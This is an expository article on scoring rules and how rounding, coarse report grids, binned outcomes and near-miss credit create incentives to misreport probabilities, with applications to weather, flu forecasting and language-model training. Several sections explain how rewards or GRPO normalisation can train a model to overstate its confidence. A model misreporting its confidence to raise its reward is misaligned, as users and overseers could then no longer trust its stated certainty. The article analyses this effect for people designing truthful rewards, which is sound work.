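# How rounding, binning and coarse reporting break truthful incentives in reward signals

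## What makes a reward truthful, and where rounding can enter

A scoring rule is a function that turns a reported probability and an outcome into a reward. Meteorologists and statisticians developed such rules to encourage forecasters to say what they think, and AI researchers now use them to train language models to state how sure they are. Suppose a model believes with probability 0.7 that its answer to a question is right, and its reward depends on the confidence it states and whether the answer is right. Under some scoring rules, the model's expected reward is highest when it states 0.7. Under others, it can expect more by stating 1, so training teaches it to overstate its confidence. Proofs that honest reporting maximizes expected reward usually assume exact numbers, but working systems round. They accept confidences only in tenths, record a nearly correct answer as wrong, or give rewards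 in whole points, and it is not obvious that the proofs still apply.

Let p be the model's belief that its answer is right, q the confidence it reports, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected score of a report is p times its score if the answer is right plus (1 − p) times its score if the answer is wrong. A best response is a report with the highest expected score.

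The word "belief" needs some care when the forecaster is a language model. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give an answer together with a numerical confidence. They point out that once the answer exists, whether it matches the reference is no longer random. A predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain whether it does. One workable reading of a 70% belief is as a frequency, meaning that the model gets seven in ten right among questions that look alike to it.

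### Rewards that pay best for 0.7

An obvious way to reward a reported confidence q is to give a score of q when the answer is right and 1 − q when it is wrong. At a belief of 0.7, the expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. Reporting 0.7 honestly scores 0.58 on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.70. Forecasters call it hedging when someone reports something other than their belief to get a higher expected score, and the term covers exaggerating confidence as well as understating it.

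The Brier reward, based on a score that Brier proposed in 1950, is one minus the squared gap between the report and the outcome. It pays 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and 1 − q² if it is wrong. At a belief of 0.7 the expected score is

0.7[1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.3[1 − q²].

The derivative of the expected score with respect to q is 1.4(1 − q) − 0.6q, or 1.4 − 2q, which is zero only at q = 0.7. The second derivative is −2, so this is a maximum. For any belief p, the derivative is 2(p − q) and the expected score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². Misreporting therefore lowers the expected score by exactly (q − p)². With a belief of 0.7, the expected score is 0.79 for an honest report, 0.75 for a report of 0.9 and 0.70 for a report of 1.

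The log score is the logarithm of the reported probability of the actual outcome, so it is log q if the answer is right and log(1 − q) if it is wrong. At a belief of 0.7, the expected score is 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q), with derivative 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q). Setting this to zero gives 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q, so again q = 0.7. This is the maximum because the second derivative is negative everywhere between 0 and 1. The Brier and log rewards differ most at the extremes. If a model reports 1 and is wrong, its Brier reward is one point lower than if it had been right, but its log score is minus infinity.

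Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's true belief maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier reward and the log score are both strictly proper. They give the zero-one score as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. It gives 1 if the outcome that the forecaster rated more likely occurs. If the forecaster's belief is 0.7, every report above 0.5, including the honest one, has an expected score of 0.7. Economists use the broader term incentive compatible for any reward under which the honest or intended behaviour is a best response, whether that behaviour is a forecast, a bid or a piece of code.

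*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better, while most recent work treats the score as a loss to minimise. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the forecasting package scoringrules, follows the loss convention and gives the Brier score as (q − y)². Subtracting this score from one gives the Brier reward.

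### Payoff lines

Once the model has stated a confidence, only two payoffs remain possible. A report is therefore, for the purpose of incentives, a pair of numbers. These are the pairs for four reports under the Brier reward:

| Report | Payoff if right | Payoff if wrong | Expected score at belief p | At p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.51 + 0.40p | 0.79 |
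| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.19 + 0.80p | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | p | 0.70 |

On a graph of expected score against the model's belief p that its answer is right, each report is a straight line from its score if the answer is wrong (at p = 0) to its score if the answer is right (at p = 1). The steeper the line, the more the score depends on the answer being right. The lines for 0.7 and 0.9 cross at a belief of 0.8, so reporting 0.7 has the higher expected score below that belief and reporting 0.9 does above it. A scoring rule is proper if, at every belief, no line is above the honest report's line, and strictly proper if every other line is below it.

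If we draw the lines for all possible reports, their upper edge forms a curve. For the Brier reward the curve is 1 − p(1 − p), and each line touches it only where the belief equals the report. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) builds a general theory on this observation. The highest of a set of straight lines always traces a convex curve (one that never bends downwards), so every truthful reward has a corresponding convex curve. The theory also covers a buyer who reports how much a good is worth to them, which is why results about auctions and forecasts often resemble each other.

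Conversely, Gneiting and Raftery prove that any convex curve G yields a proper rule, and any strictly convex curve a strictly proper one, if each report q receives the payoffs of the line that touches G at q. Those payoffs are G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the answer is right and G(q) − qG′(q) if it is wrong, where G′ is the slope of G. The curve 1 − p(1 − p), for example, gives the Brier reward. The vertical gap at p between the curve and the line for q is the expected reward that a model with belief p loses by reporting q. For the Brier reward the gap is (p − q)², and for the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Apart from the tie at 0.5, the zero-one score has only two distinct lines, which form a V.

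Some changes to a reward keep it truthful. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant stretches the graph vertically, and adding a constant shifts all the lines equally, so the line that was highest at a given belief stays highest. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2006) gives a slightly stronger version, in which the added term may depend on the outcome but not on the report. Damani and colleagues use such a term in their reward, which is 1 for a correct answer minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome. For a given answer, the added 1 doesn't affect which confidence has the highest expected reward. Rounding a reward is not one of these changes, however small the rounding step.

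### The rewards that train language models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of language models, gave the method its name. Its developers replaced a learned reward with a verifier, a function that checks the answer and returns a reward. After pilot runs, they set the reward at 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They used about 30,000 prompts, roughly half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with checkable constraints. Damani and colleagues describe the more usual choice of 1 and 0. Using 10 instead of 1 would be a harmless rescaling if the reward were the whole objective, but the Tulu 3 objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and a larger reward makes that penalty relatively weaker. Under either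 choice, the confidence the model states does not affect its reward.

Many tasks have no such check, so developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) details the most common design, in which people compare pairs of responses. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the model's predicted probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A difference of 0.85 corresponds to a probability of about 0.7. Training maximises the logarithm of the probability given to the response that people chose, so the reward model is trained under a log score, with the human choice as the outcome. Adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences matter. Lambert also describes outcome reward models, which learn from labels of right and wrong for whole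 answers, and process reward models, which learn from a label for each step of the reasoning.

Either source of reward then has to change the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several answers to one prompt and compares them with each other. Most RLVR systems use it, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey. If answer i receives reward rᵢ, its advantage is

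Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and six of eight sampled answers are right. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A reward of 10 instead of 1 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common factor. If all eight answers get the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. Implementations prevent this, for instance by setting a small minimum for the denominator, as the formula in *OR Else* (2026) does, and every advantage in the group is then zero.

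### What an incentive means for a trained policy

Saying that a model has an incentive to report 0.9 means that training pushes it towards that report. The model need not weigh up payoffs, or even represent the reward. Lambert explains that an update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and leaves the policy (the model considered as a rule for producing outputs) unchanged if it is zero. Repeated over many thousands of samples, these updates move the policy towards whatever has scored higher.

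Suppose a model gives the same answer to a prompt twice, once with confidence 0.7 and once with 0.9, and over many such prompts the answer is right seven times in ten. When the answer is right, the Brier rewards are 0.91 and 0.99, so the 0.9 report scores 0.04 above their mean. When it is wrong, the rewards are 0.51 and 0.19, so the 0.9 report scores 0.16 below their mean. Its average margin relative to the mean is 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02. Updates proportional to these margins therefore make 0.9 less common and 0.7 more common, even though 0.9 earns the higher reward on most prompts. This effect is small compared with the noise, and training can only reinforce confidences that the model sometimes states.

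GRPO upsets this balance by dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of two with unequal rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1, whatever the gap between the rewards. The report of 0.9 now gets +1 seven times in ten and −1 three times in ten, an average of +0.4, so training favours overconfidence even though the Brier reward is strictly proper. Properness concerns expected reward, so it carries over to a trained policy only as far as the policy's updates follow expected reward. A group of two is an extreme case, and larger groups that mix right and wrong answers should be less affected, because the same standard deviation then divides the gains and the losses. RLOO, a related method in Lambert's account, avoids the problem by subtracting the average reward of the other samples without dividing.

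### Where a quantiser can stand

A quantiser maps many possible values to a few allowed ones, and its step is the gap between neighbouring allowed values. With a step of 0.1, for example, 0.73 becomes 0.7. A quantiser can occur at six points between a model's belief and the update that changes the model.

- The report. The model may have to choose from a report grid, a finite set of probabilities or intervals. The grid might hold the eleven multiples of 0.1 from 0 to 1, or a handful of ranges such as "60 to 80 per cent".
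- The outcome or label. A program that passes nine of its ten tests may go into the data as a failure. The labels for reasoning steps that Lambert describes typically take three values, −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and 1 for correct.
- The reward. A scorer can compute a Brier reward of 0.91 and pay 0.9, or 1. The survey of reinforcement learning allows for verifiers that return whole numbers from 0 up to some maximum.
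- The bins of a calibration measure. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. The expected calibration error (ECE), a binned calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers. Damani and colleagues use ten bins.
- The verifier's acceptance rule. A verifier that returns only right or wrong has to draw a line somewhere among all possible answers. Damani and colleagues require an exact match of text for factual questions and use a mathematical equivalence checker for mathematics. Tulu 3's verifier for competition problems looks for the final answer in three different ways before comparing it with the reference. Numerical tolerances and pass marks belong here too.
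- The judge's rating scale. A person or a language model that grades responses usually does so on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, and has to fit any finer opinion onto one of those marks.

A single training run can contain several of these. A judge might grade an essay from 1 to 5, and a script might then turn grades of 4 and above into a reward of 1 and the rest into 0, so the essay's quality is quantised twice before the model receives a reward.

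## Restricting which probabilities may be reported

Suppose a model must report its confidence in tenths and believes its answer is right with probability 0.73. No allowed report equals its belief, so the definition of a proper scoring rule no longer quite applies. A designer can still want the model to choose the report that represents its belief, presumably 0.7. Whether that report is the model's best response depends on the scoring rule and on which beliefs the designer assigns to each report.

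### Where the best report changes

Every allowed report still has a straight payoff line, but there are now finitely many lines, so their upper edge is a chain of straight segments instead of a smooth curve. Each segment covers the beliefs at which one report is best, and two neighbouring reports tie at each corner. Each report is best on at most one interval, because if its line is above another at two beliefs, it is also above it everywhere between them. Under a strictly proper rule, every allowed report is best at some belief, since a report of 0.7, for example, beats every other report at a belief of 0.7. A grid of eleven reports therefore divides the beliefs from 0 to 1 into eleven intervals, and the scoring rule determines their boundaries.

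Under the Brier reward, a model with belief p that reports q gets an expected reward (q − p)² lower than if it reported p, so its best allowed report is the one nearest to p. Two neighbouring allowed reports a and b give the same expected reward when p is at their midpoint, (a + b)/2. If only tenths are allowed, the model does best by rounding p to the nearest tenth, which lowers its expected reward by at most 0.05², or 0.0025.

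Under the log score, a and b tie when

p log a + (1 − p) log(1 − a) = p log b + (1 − p) log(1 − b).

Collecting terms gives p log(b/a) = (1 − p) log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)], and so

p = L / [L + log(b/a)], where L = log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].

For reports of 0.90 and 0.99, L is log 10, or 2.303, and log(b/a) is log 1.1, or 0.095. The two reports tie at a belief of 2.303/2.398 = 0.960, while the midpoint is 0.945. By moving from 0.90 to 0.99, the model gains 0.095 if its answer is right and loses 2.303 if it is wrong, so it should move only if it expects to be right at least 24 times as often as wrong. A model with a belief of 0.95 should report 0.99 under the Brier reward, because 0.99 is nearer. Under the log score it should report 0.90, which has an expected score of −0.215, compared with −0.240 for 0.99.

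The two rules hardly differ in the middle of the scale, where the log score puts the boundary between reporting 0.5 and 0.6 at 0.5503. The boundary between 0.8 and 0.9 is at 0.855. A wrong answer reported at 1 scores minus infinity, so reporting 1 is best only for a model that is completely certain. On a grid of tenths, a model that is 99.9% sure should therefore report 0.9. A reader who took 0.9 to mean "somewhere from 0.85 to 0.95" would badly underestimate the model's confidence.

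These boundaries follow from a result of Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery set out. Under mild conditions, a proper rule for a yes-or-no event is equivalent to a weighted collection of simple decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, each with a threshold probability above which it is right to act. Changing a report from a to b affects only the decisions with thresholds between a and b, so the two reports tie at the weighted average of those thresholds. The Brier reward weights all thresholds equally, which gives the midpoint. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/[t(1 − t)], which is about nine times as large at 0.99 as at 0.90, so the average rises to 0.960.

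Restricting the reports does not by itself break the incentives. The designer can infer from the model's best report which interval its belief lies in, provided the designer derives the intervals from the scoring rule. On a finite grid, this only requires comparing the expected scores of all the reports at each belief. The same calculation applies when a language model rounds its own confidence without being required to. Problems arise when someone fixes the intervals first and then picks a scoring rule whose boundaries fall elsewhere.

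### Ranges scored by their midpoints

Weather services often publish a range, such as a 10 to 20 per cent chance of rain. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, Mitchell and Ferro (2017) study how to score such forecasts. They assume that the forecaster can compute an exact probability but must choose one range from a fixed list that covers 0 to 1. A scoring rule is proper for ranges if the range containing the forecaster's belief always has the best expected score. Rounded numbers are a special case, since a forecast of 20 per cent, rounded to the nearest 10, stands for the range from 15 to 25 per cent. Mitchell and Ferro treat scores as losses, so lower is better. They write X for the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not.

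The natural approach is to treat a range as if the forecaster had reported its midpoint m, and to charge the Brier loss (m − X)². Mitchell and Ferro prove that this is proper if and only if all the ranges are equally wide. The reason is visible from the midpoint rule for the Brier reward. Take two neighbouring ranges, one from a to b and the other from b to c. Their midpoints are (a + b)/2 and (b + c)/2, and the forecaster switches halfway between these, at (a + 2b + c)/4. Honest reporting requires a switch at b. The error is

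(a + 2b + c)/4 − b = [(c − b) − (b − a)]/4,

a quarter of the difference between the two widths. If the widths are equal there is no error. Otherwise the switch falls inside the wider range, and a forecaster whose belief is just inside the wider range does better by naming the narrower one.

The error can be large when the ranges are very unequal. Suppose a model may answer "below 50%", "50 to 90%" or "90 to 100%". The midpoints are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.95, so the best answer changes at beliefs of 0.475 and 0.825. A model with a belief of 0.83 then minimizes its expected loss by answering "90 to 100%". Training on this loss would teach it to be overconfident, even though the Brier score is strictly proper for exact reports.

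Equal widths solve the problem only for the Brier score. With ten equal ranges scored at their midpoints, the formula for the log score puts the switch between the top two ranges (midpoints 0.85 and 0.95) at 0.908 instead of 0.9. Mitchell and Ferro also consider scoring each range at another fixed fraction of the way along it. Their condition then requires the widths to grow or shrink by a constant factor. For example, scoring a third of the way along works only if each range is twice as wide as the one before.

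### A fair bet at each boundary

What does a rule that is proper for ranges have to look like in general? Just below a boundary b, the lower range must have the smaller expected loss, and just above it the upper range must. The expected loss of naming a given range is a straight line in the forecaster's belief, with no jumps, so the two ranges must tie at b itself. If s(lower, X) and s(upper, X) are their losses, the condition is

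b[s(lower, 1) − s(upper, 1)] + (1 − b)[s(lower, 0) − s(upper, 0)] = 0.

This fixes the ratio between the two brackets, and Mitchell and Ferro conclude that

s(lower, X) − s(upper, X) = γ(X − b)

for some constant γ. The constant cannot be negative, because the lower range would then be better above the boundary and worse below it.

It helps to think of γ as the size of a bet. A forecaster who moves up one range saves γ(1 − b) if it rains and pays an extra γb if it stays dry. At a boundary of 0.10 with γ = 1, that is a gain of 0.90 against a loss of 0.10, which is a fair bet for someone who gives rain a probability of exactly 0.10 and a good one for anyone who thinks rain more likely. Adding up the bets gives the general form. If b₁, b₂ and so on are the boundaries in ascending order, the loss for the k-th range is

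s(k, X) = f(X) − [γ₁(X − b₁) + … + γₖ₋₁(X − bₖ₋₁)],

where f can be any function of the outcome. To name a range is to accept the bets at all the boundaries below it. A forecaster with a belief of 0.23 expects to gain from every bet at a boundary under 0.23 and to lose on every bet above, so the best choice is the range that contains 0.23. The argument works for any list of ranges and any positive stakes. However uneven the ranges, then, truthful scoring rules for them exist.

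A tie at the boundary is unavoidable, because no payment can make a forecaster with a belief of exactly 0.10 strictly prefer one of the two ranges that meet there. Frongillo and Kash make the same observation about rounding down to a whole number. No score can strictly elicit the rounded value, because it jumps at each whole number while expected scores change continuously.

The stakes are free, so a designer needs some way to choose them. Mitchell and Ferro start from a familiar rule for exact probabilities and require the loss for ranges to approach it as the ranges shrink. For the Brier score, using midpoints, the result for a range from a to b is, apart from a constant,

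(X − a)(X − b).

This equals the midpoint loss minus the square of half the range's width. Unlike Dawid's harmless additions to a score, this correction depends on the report, so it does move the boundaries, and it moves them to the right places. With belief p, the expected corrected loss is

p(1 − p) + (p − a)(p − b).

The first term is the same for every range. The second is negative if p lies between a and b and positive if p lies outside, so the range containing p always has the lowest expected loss. When the ranges have equal widths, the correction is the same for all of them, so midpoint scoring was already proper without it.

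The log score can also be corrected, though Mitchell and Ferro found no equally simple formula for it. In the example with ten equal ranges, lowering the loss for reporting the top range by 0.0098, whatever the outcome, moves that range's lower boundary from 0.908 back to 0.9.

### The Met Office's ranges

Britain's Met Office uses fifteen ranges. Their boundaries are the multiples of 0.1 from 0 to 1, together with 0.025, 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.105 should name the range from 0.10 to 0.20. These are the expected losses for that range and the one below it:

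| Range named | Midpoint | Expected midpoint loss | Squared half-width | Expected corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.0949 | 0.0006 | 0.0943 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.150 | 0.0960 | 0.0025 | 0.0935 |

For a belief of 0.105, midpoint scoring gives the lower range the smaller expected loss, because 0.105 is closer to that range's midpoint of 0.075 than to the upper range's midpoint of 0.150. Subtracting each range's squared half-width reverses the order. Midpoint scoring favors the lower range up to 0.1125, so forecasters with beliefs from 0.10 to 0.1125 understate them. At the other end of the upper range, forecasters with beliefs from 0.1875 to 0.20 overstate them, because the next range up is also narrow. The Met Office's scale has seven such bands, which together cover about 8% of it.

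The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's thirteen ranges have boundaries at 0, 0.025, 0.075, 0.15, then every 0.1 from 0.25 to 0.85, then 0.925, 0.975 and 1. The bands where a forecaster would hedge cover under 4% of the scale. They are all near the ends, where the ranges get narrower, so hedging always moves a forecast towards 0 or 1.

The Australian ranges have a simpler remedy than the corrected loss. Each range contains the beliefs that round to one of the values 0, 5, 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, 95 and 100 per cent. If a scorer applies the Brier loss to those round values instead of to the midpoints, the best report changes only at the range boundaries and the rule is proper. No set of values does the same for the Met Office's ranges. Each boundary would have to lie halfway between the values on either side of it, so starting from a value x for the first range, the next five would have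 to be 0.05 − x, 0.05 + x, 0.15 − x, 0.25 + x and 0.25 − x. The values must also be in ascending order, which would require x to be positive for the second to be below the third and negative for the fifth to be below the sixth.

### How often forecasters would hedge

To see how much this matters in practice, Mitchell and Ferro took exact rain probabilities from the two weather services. The British data covered two sites, 58 lead times from 6 to 348 hours, and about two years of daily forecasts for each combination. The Australian data covered 18 sites and seven lead times from 12 to 156 hours, over 290 days. Mitchell and Ferro treated each probability as the forecaster's true belief and worked out which range would have the lowest expected loss under midpoint scoring. If that range did not contain the probability, they counted a hedge. The rates therefore measure how often hedging would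 have lowered the expected loss on real forecasts, and are not evidence that any forecaster hedged.

For forecasts 12 hours ahead, forecasters could gain by hedging on about 5% of occasions at Heathrow and 11.5% at Perth. The Perth figure is about three times the share of the scale that the Australian bands cover, so forecasts there must have clustered around the boundaries near 0 and 1. When Mitchell and Ferro applied the Australian ranges to the Heathrow forecasts, the rate was 6%, and the hedges moved to the ends of the scale, as at Perth. The ranges determine which beliefs make hedging advantageous, but the local climate and the forecasting system determine how often those beliefs occur, so it is hard to judge a set of ranges by inspection alone.

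Across Australian sites and lead times, the rate ranged from about 0 to 20%, although the paper's closing summary gives an overall range of about 0 to 15%. The rate was generally higher for forecasts made closer to the day. At the two British sites, it never went much above 12% and was lowest at the longest lead times.

Mitchell and Ferro found no material difference in measured skill between midpoint scoring and the corrected rule, at Heathrow across lead times or at all 18 Australian sites for forecasts 12 hours ahead. They define skill so that a forecaster who knows only the local climate scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 1. The result is unsurprising because a hedge only moves a forecast to the neighbouring range, and for the same Met Office range and outcome, the two losses they compared differ by less than 0.0024.

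Mitchell and Ferro still regard the hedging as serious, because a skill score computed from hedged forecasts doesn't describe what the forecaster believed. With these two sets of ranges, hedging does little harm to any one forecast, since the belief lies at most 0.0125 outside the published range. With ranges as uneven as "50 to 90%" and "90 to 100%", the gap reaches 0.075. Hedging is more worrying for anyone who monitors a system by its average score, because one forecast in ten can be a hedge without this being detectable from the average.

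### Three or more outcomes

Every division of the belief scale into ranges has a truthful scoring rule when there are two outcomes, but some reasonable-looking divisions have none when there are three. *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions* (Nicolas Lambert and Yoav Shoham, 2009) studies questions about a future event where the respondent must select exactly one answer and is paid according to that answer and what happens. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for payments that make the truthful answer the best one.

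Suppose tomorrow will bring sun, rain or snow. A belief is now three probabilities that add up to 1, which we can draw as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty of each outcome. A multiple-choice question divides the triangle into regions, one for each answer. Frongillo and Kash, generalising a theorem of Lambert and Shoham, state that suitable payments exist if and only if the regions form a power diagram.

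In a power diagram, each answer has a point, called its site, and each site has a weight. A belief belongs to the site for which the squared distance between them, minus the site's weight, is smallest. If all the weights are equal, each belief belongs to the nearest site. Raising one site's weight pushes its region's borders outwards, but the borders stay straight and keep their directions.

Comparing expected payments is equivalent to comparing distances in a power diagram. The expected payment for an answer is linear in the belief, so each answer has a plane above the triangle where it had a line before, and the best answer at a belief is the one whose plane is highest there. The squared distance from a belief p to a site s is |p|² − 2s·p + |s|². The term |p|² is the same for all sites, so it doesn't affect which distance is smallest, and the remaining terms are linear in p. Any power diagram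 therefore gives a set of payments, and vice versa.

*Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) illustrates the theorem with the same three kinds of weather. If the question is which outcome is most likely, paying 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise makes it best to answer honestly. The regions are three equal pieces that meet at the centre of the triangle, and the sites can be its corners. Changing the payments moves the borders. If correctly naming snow pays 3 instead, someone who believes in sun at 45%, rain at 35% and snow at 20% should answer snow, because the expected payment is 0.60, against 0.45 for sun. The new regions still form a power diagram, but they no longer match the question of which outcome is most likely.

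Now suppose a designer wants three answers: "sun is at least 50% likely", "sun is less likely than that, and rain is likelier than snow", and "sun is less likely than that, and snow is likelier than rain". In the triangle, a horizontal line halfway up cuts off the sun region, and a vertical line divides the lower part into rain on the left and snow on the right, so the borders form a T. All three regions are convex: a straight line between any two beliefs in a region stays inside it. Yet no payments can make each answer the best one only in its own region. The sun and rain answers would have to tie along the left half of the horizontal line, and because expected payments are linear in the beliefs, they would then tie along the whole line. The same goes for sun and snow, so rain and snow would also tie along the whole line. Below the line, either one of those two answers would be better at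 every belief or they would tie at every belief, so there could be no vertical border between them.

In general, forming a power diagram is a stronger condition than having convex regions, according to an abstract for a talk at Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop*. This example can be fixed by asking everyone both whether sun is at least 50% likely and which of rain and snow is likelier, and rewarding each answer separately. The vertical line then continues up to the sun corner, and the four regions form a power diagram.

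With more outcomes a drawing no longer helps, but Borgwardt and Frongillo give a test that a computer can run quickly. The designer describes each region by its straight borders. A linear program then looks for sites where the line between two neighbouring sites is perpendicular to their shared border, and for constants that put every border in the right position. Any solution also gives the payments, and if there is none, no payments can make the question truthful. The T-shaped division has no solution because the sun site would have to be directly above both the rain site and the snow site, which would have to be side by side.

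Convexity can fail even with two outcomes, if one answer covers two separate ranges. The question "Is your probability between 0.4 and 0.6?" fails because "no" covers beliefs at both ends of the scale. Each answer's expected payoff is a straight line in the probability, so if "no" paid more than "yes" at 0.3 and at 0.7, it would also pay more at 0.5. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) extends the theorem to payments that depend on several independent observations of the same uncertain quantity, which makes some otherwise impossible questions possible. With two observations, the probability that they differ is 2p(1 − p), which is above 0.48 exactly when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. A designer can therefore pay a flat 0.48 for "no", and for "yes" pay 1 if the two outcomes differ and nothing if they match.

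## Binning outcomes and rounding labels

Even when a forecaster may report any probability, the record of what happened can be coarse. It may give only the week in which a flu season peaked, or only the majority label from five annotators. If outcomes go into bins that do not overlap, honest reporting is still a best response, but the score does not reflect differences within a bin. If the scorer also gives credit for neighbouring bins, a forecaster can gain by misreporting. If a rounded label replaces the quantity the designer cares about, the best response is an honest report about the label rather than about that quantity.

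### Bins that do not overlap

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a yearly influenza forecasting contest called FluSight. For several years, teams forecast the percentage of outpatient visits that were for flu-like illness. According to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, each team assigned probabilities to bins that were a tenth of a percentage point wide from 0 to 13%, and to one last bin for everything higher.

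Suppose a forecaster believes that bin b has probability P(b) and reports Q(b). Under the log score, the expected score is the sum of P(b) log Q(b) over all bins. This is the ordinary expected log score for predicting which bin the outcome will fall in, so it is highest when Q equals P. The same argument works for any strictly proper score. The forecaster's beliefs about where the outcome will fall inside a bin do not affect the sum, so a team that expects 14% and a team that expects 40% can submit the same forecast and get the same score. The score is therefore proper but not strictly proper for the full distribution.

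Losing the differences between outcomes in the same bin matters more in training than in a contest. If the label is whether a program passes all ten tests, a model can learn the true probability of a full pass. But the reward gives it no reason to prefer a program that passes nine tests to one that doesn't start. The choice between them then depends on the rest of the training objective, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

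Narrow bins have the opposite drawback, because a small error can put an outcome in the wrong bin. The CDC, for example, revises its flu figures for weeks as late reports arrive from clinics. Suppose a forecast gives 60% to the bin from 2.0 to 2.1% and 5% to the next bin up. If a revision moves the outcome from 2.09 to 2.11%, the log score falls from −0.51 to −3.00, although the difference is too small to matter to public health officials.

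### Credit for near misses

The contest's organisers dealt with this by counting near misses as successes. FluSight judged forecasts qualitatively in 2013–14, adopted the log score in 2014–15 and modified it before the next season, according to Lutz and colleagues (2019), in *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*. For 2015–16, McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, give the formula as the logarithm of the total probability in the observed bin and the bins on either side of it. The general version, the multibin log score, counts d bins on each side:

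score = log(p(y − d) + … + p(y) + … + p(y + d)),

where y is the observed bin and p(t) is the probability that the forecast gave to bin t. The organisers later used d = 5 for flu levels, a margin of half a percentage point, and d = 1 for the week when the season starts or peaks.

Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018), in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, write that the hosts designed the score in consultation with the teams and chose margins too small to have much effect on policymakers' decisions. The score is also easy to interpret, because averaging a team's scores and undoing the logarithm gives the typical probability (a geometric average) that the team placed within the margin around the truth.

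Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, shows what this does to incentives. Take a forecast and blur it, by spreading each bin's probability equally over that bin and its d neighbours on each side. The blurred forecast gives bin t the probability

p̃(t) = [p(t − d) + … + p(t + d)] / (2d + 1).

The numerator is the sum inside the multibin score, so

multibin score = log p̃(y) + log(2d + 1).

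The last term is a constant, so the forecaster is in effect receiving the ordinary log score of the blurred forecast. Because that score is strictly proper, its expected value would be highest if the blurred forecast equalled the forecaster's belief. An honest forecast is too spread out after blurring. The forecaster should therefore submit something sharper than the belief, so that the blurring brings it back. (Bracher assumes that the forecast puts no probability on the outermost d bins at either end, which adding empty bins always achieves.)

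In Bracher's simplest example, a forecaster is sure that the flu season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5 and thinks the three equally likely. With d = 1, an honest forecast and a false claim of certainty about week 4 score as follows:

| Actual peak | Honest forecast | Certain of week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Week 3 | log(2/3) = −0.405 | log 1 = 0 |
| Week 4 | log 1 = 0 | log 1 = 0 |
| Week 5 | log(2/3) = −0.405 | log 1 = 0 |
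| Expected score | −0.270 | 0 |

The false claim scores higher than the honest forecast for two of the three possible weeks and the same for the third. Blurring a forecast that puts all its probability on week 4 gives exactly one third to each of the three weeks, which is what the forecaster believes.

Other beliefs lead to stranger reports. If the forecaster gives week 4 a probability of one third and weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 one sixth each, the best forecast puts half on week 3, half on week 5 and nothing on week 4, the most likely week. This raises the expected score from −0.637, for the honest forecast, to −0.462. A forecaster who gives week 2 a probability of 60%, and smaller probabilities to the four weeks after it, does best by putting about 91% on week 3, which they believe has only a 20% chance. This last belief isn't the blurred version of any forecast, so the best forecast is the one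 whose blurred version is closest to it, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Bracher tested how much this mattered using the national forecasts submitted in 2016–17 by a Los Alamos National Laboratory team that had been among the strongest for several years. Bracher treated each forecast as the team's true belief, computed the report that would maximise the expected multibin score, and scored both versions against what happened. The average score for one-week-ahead forecasts rose from −0.30 to −0.19, so the typical probability within the margin rose from about 74% to 83%. Scores for the other six quantities rose by between 0.03 and 0.07. The altered forecasts of flu levels were rows of spikes with gaps between them, which would be of little use to a health department. The test covered only one team in one season, but scores rose for all seven quantities without any new information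 about influenza.

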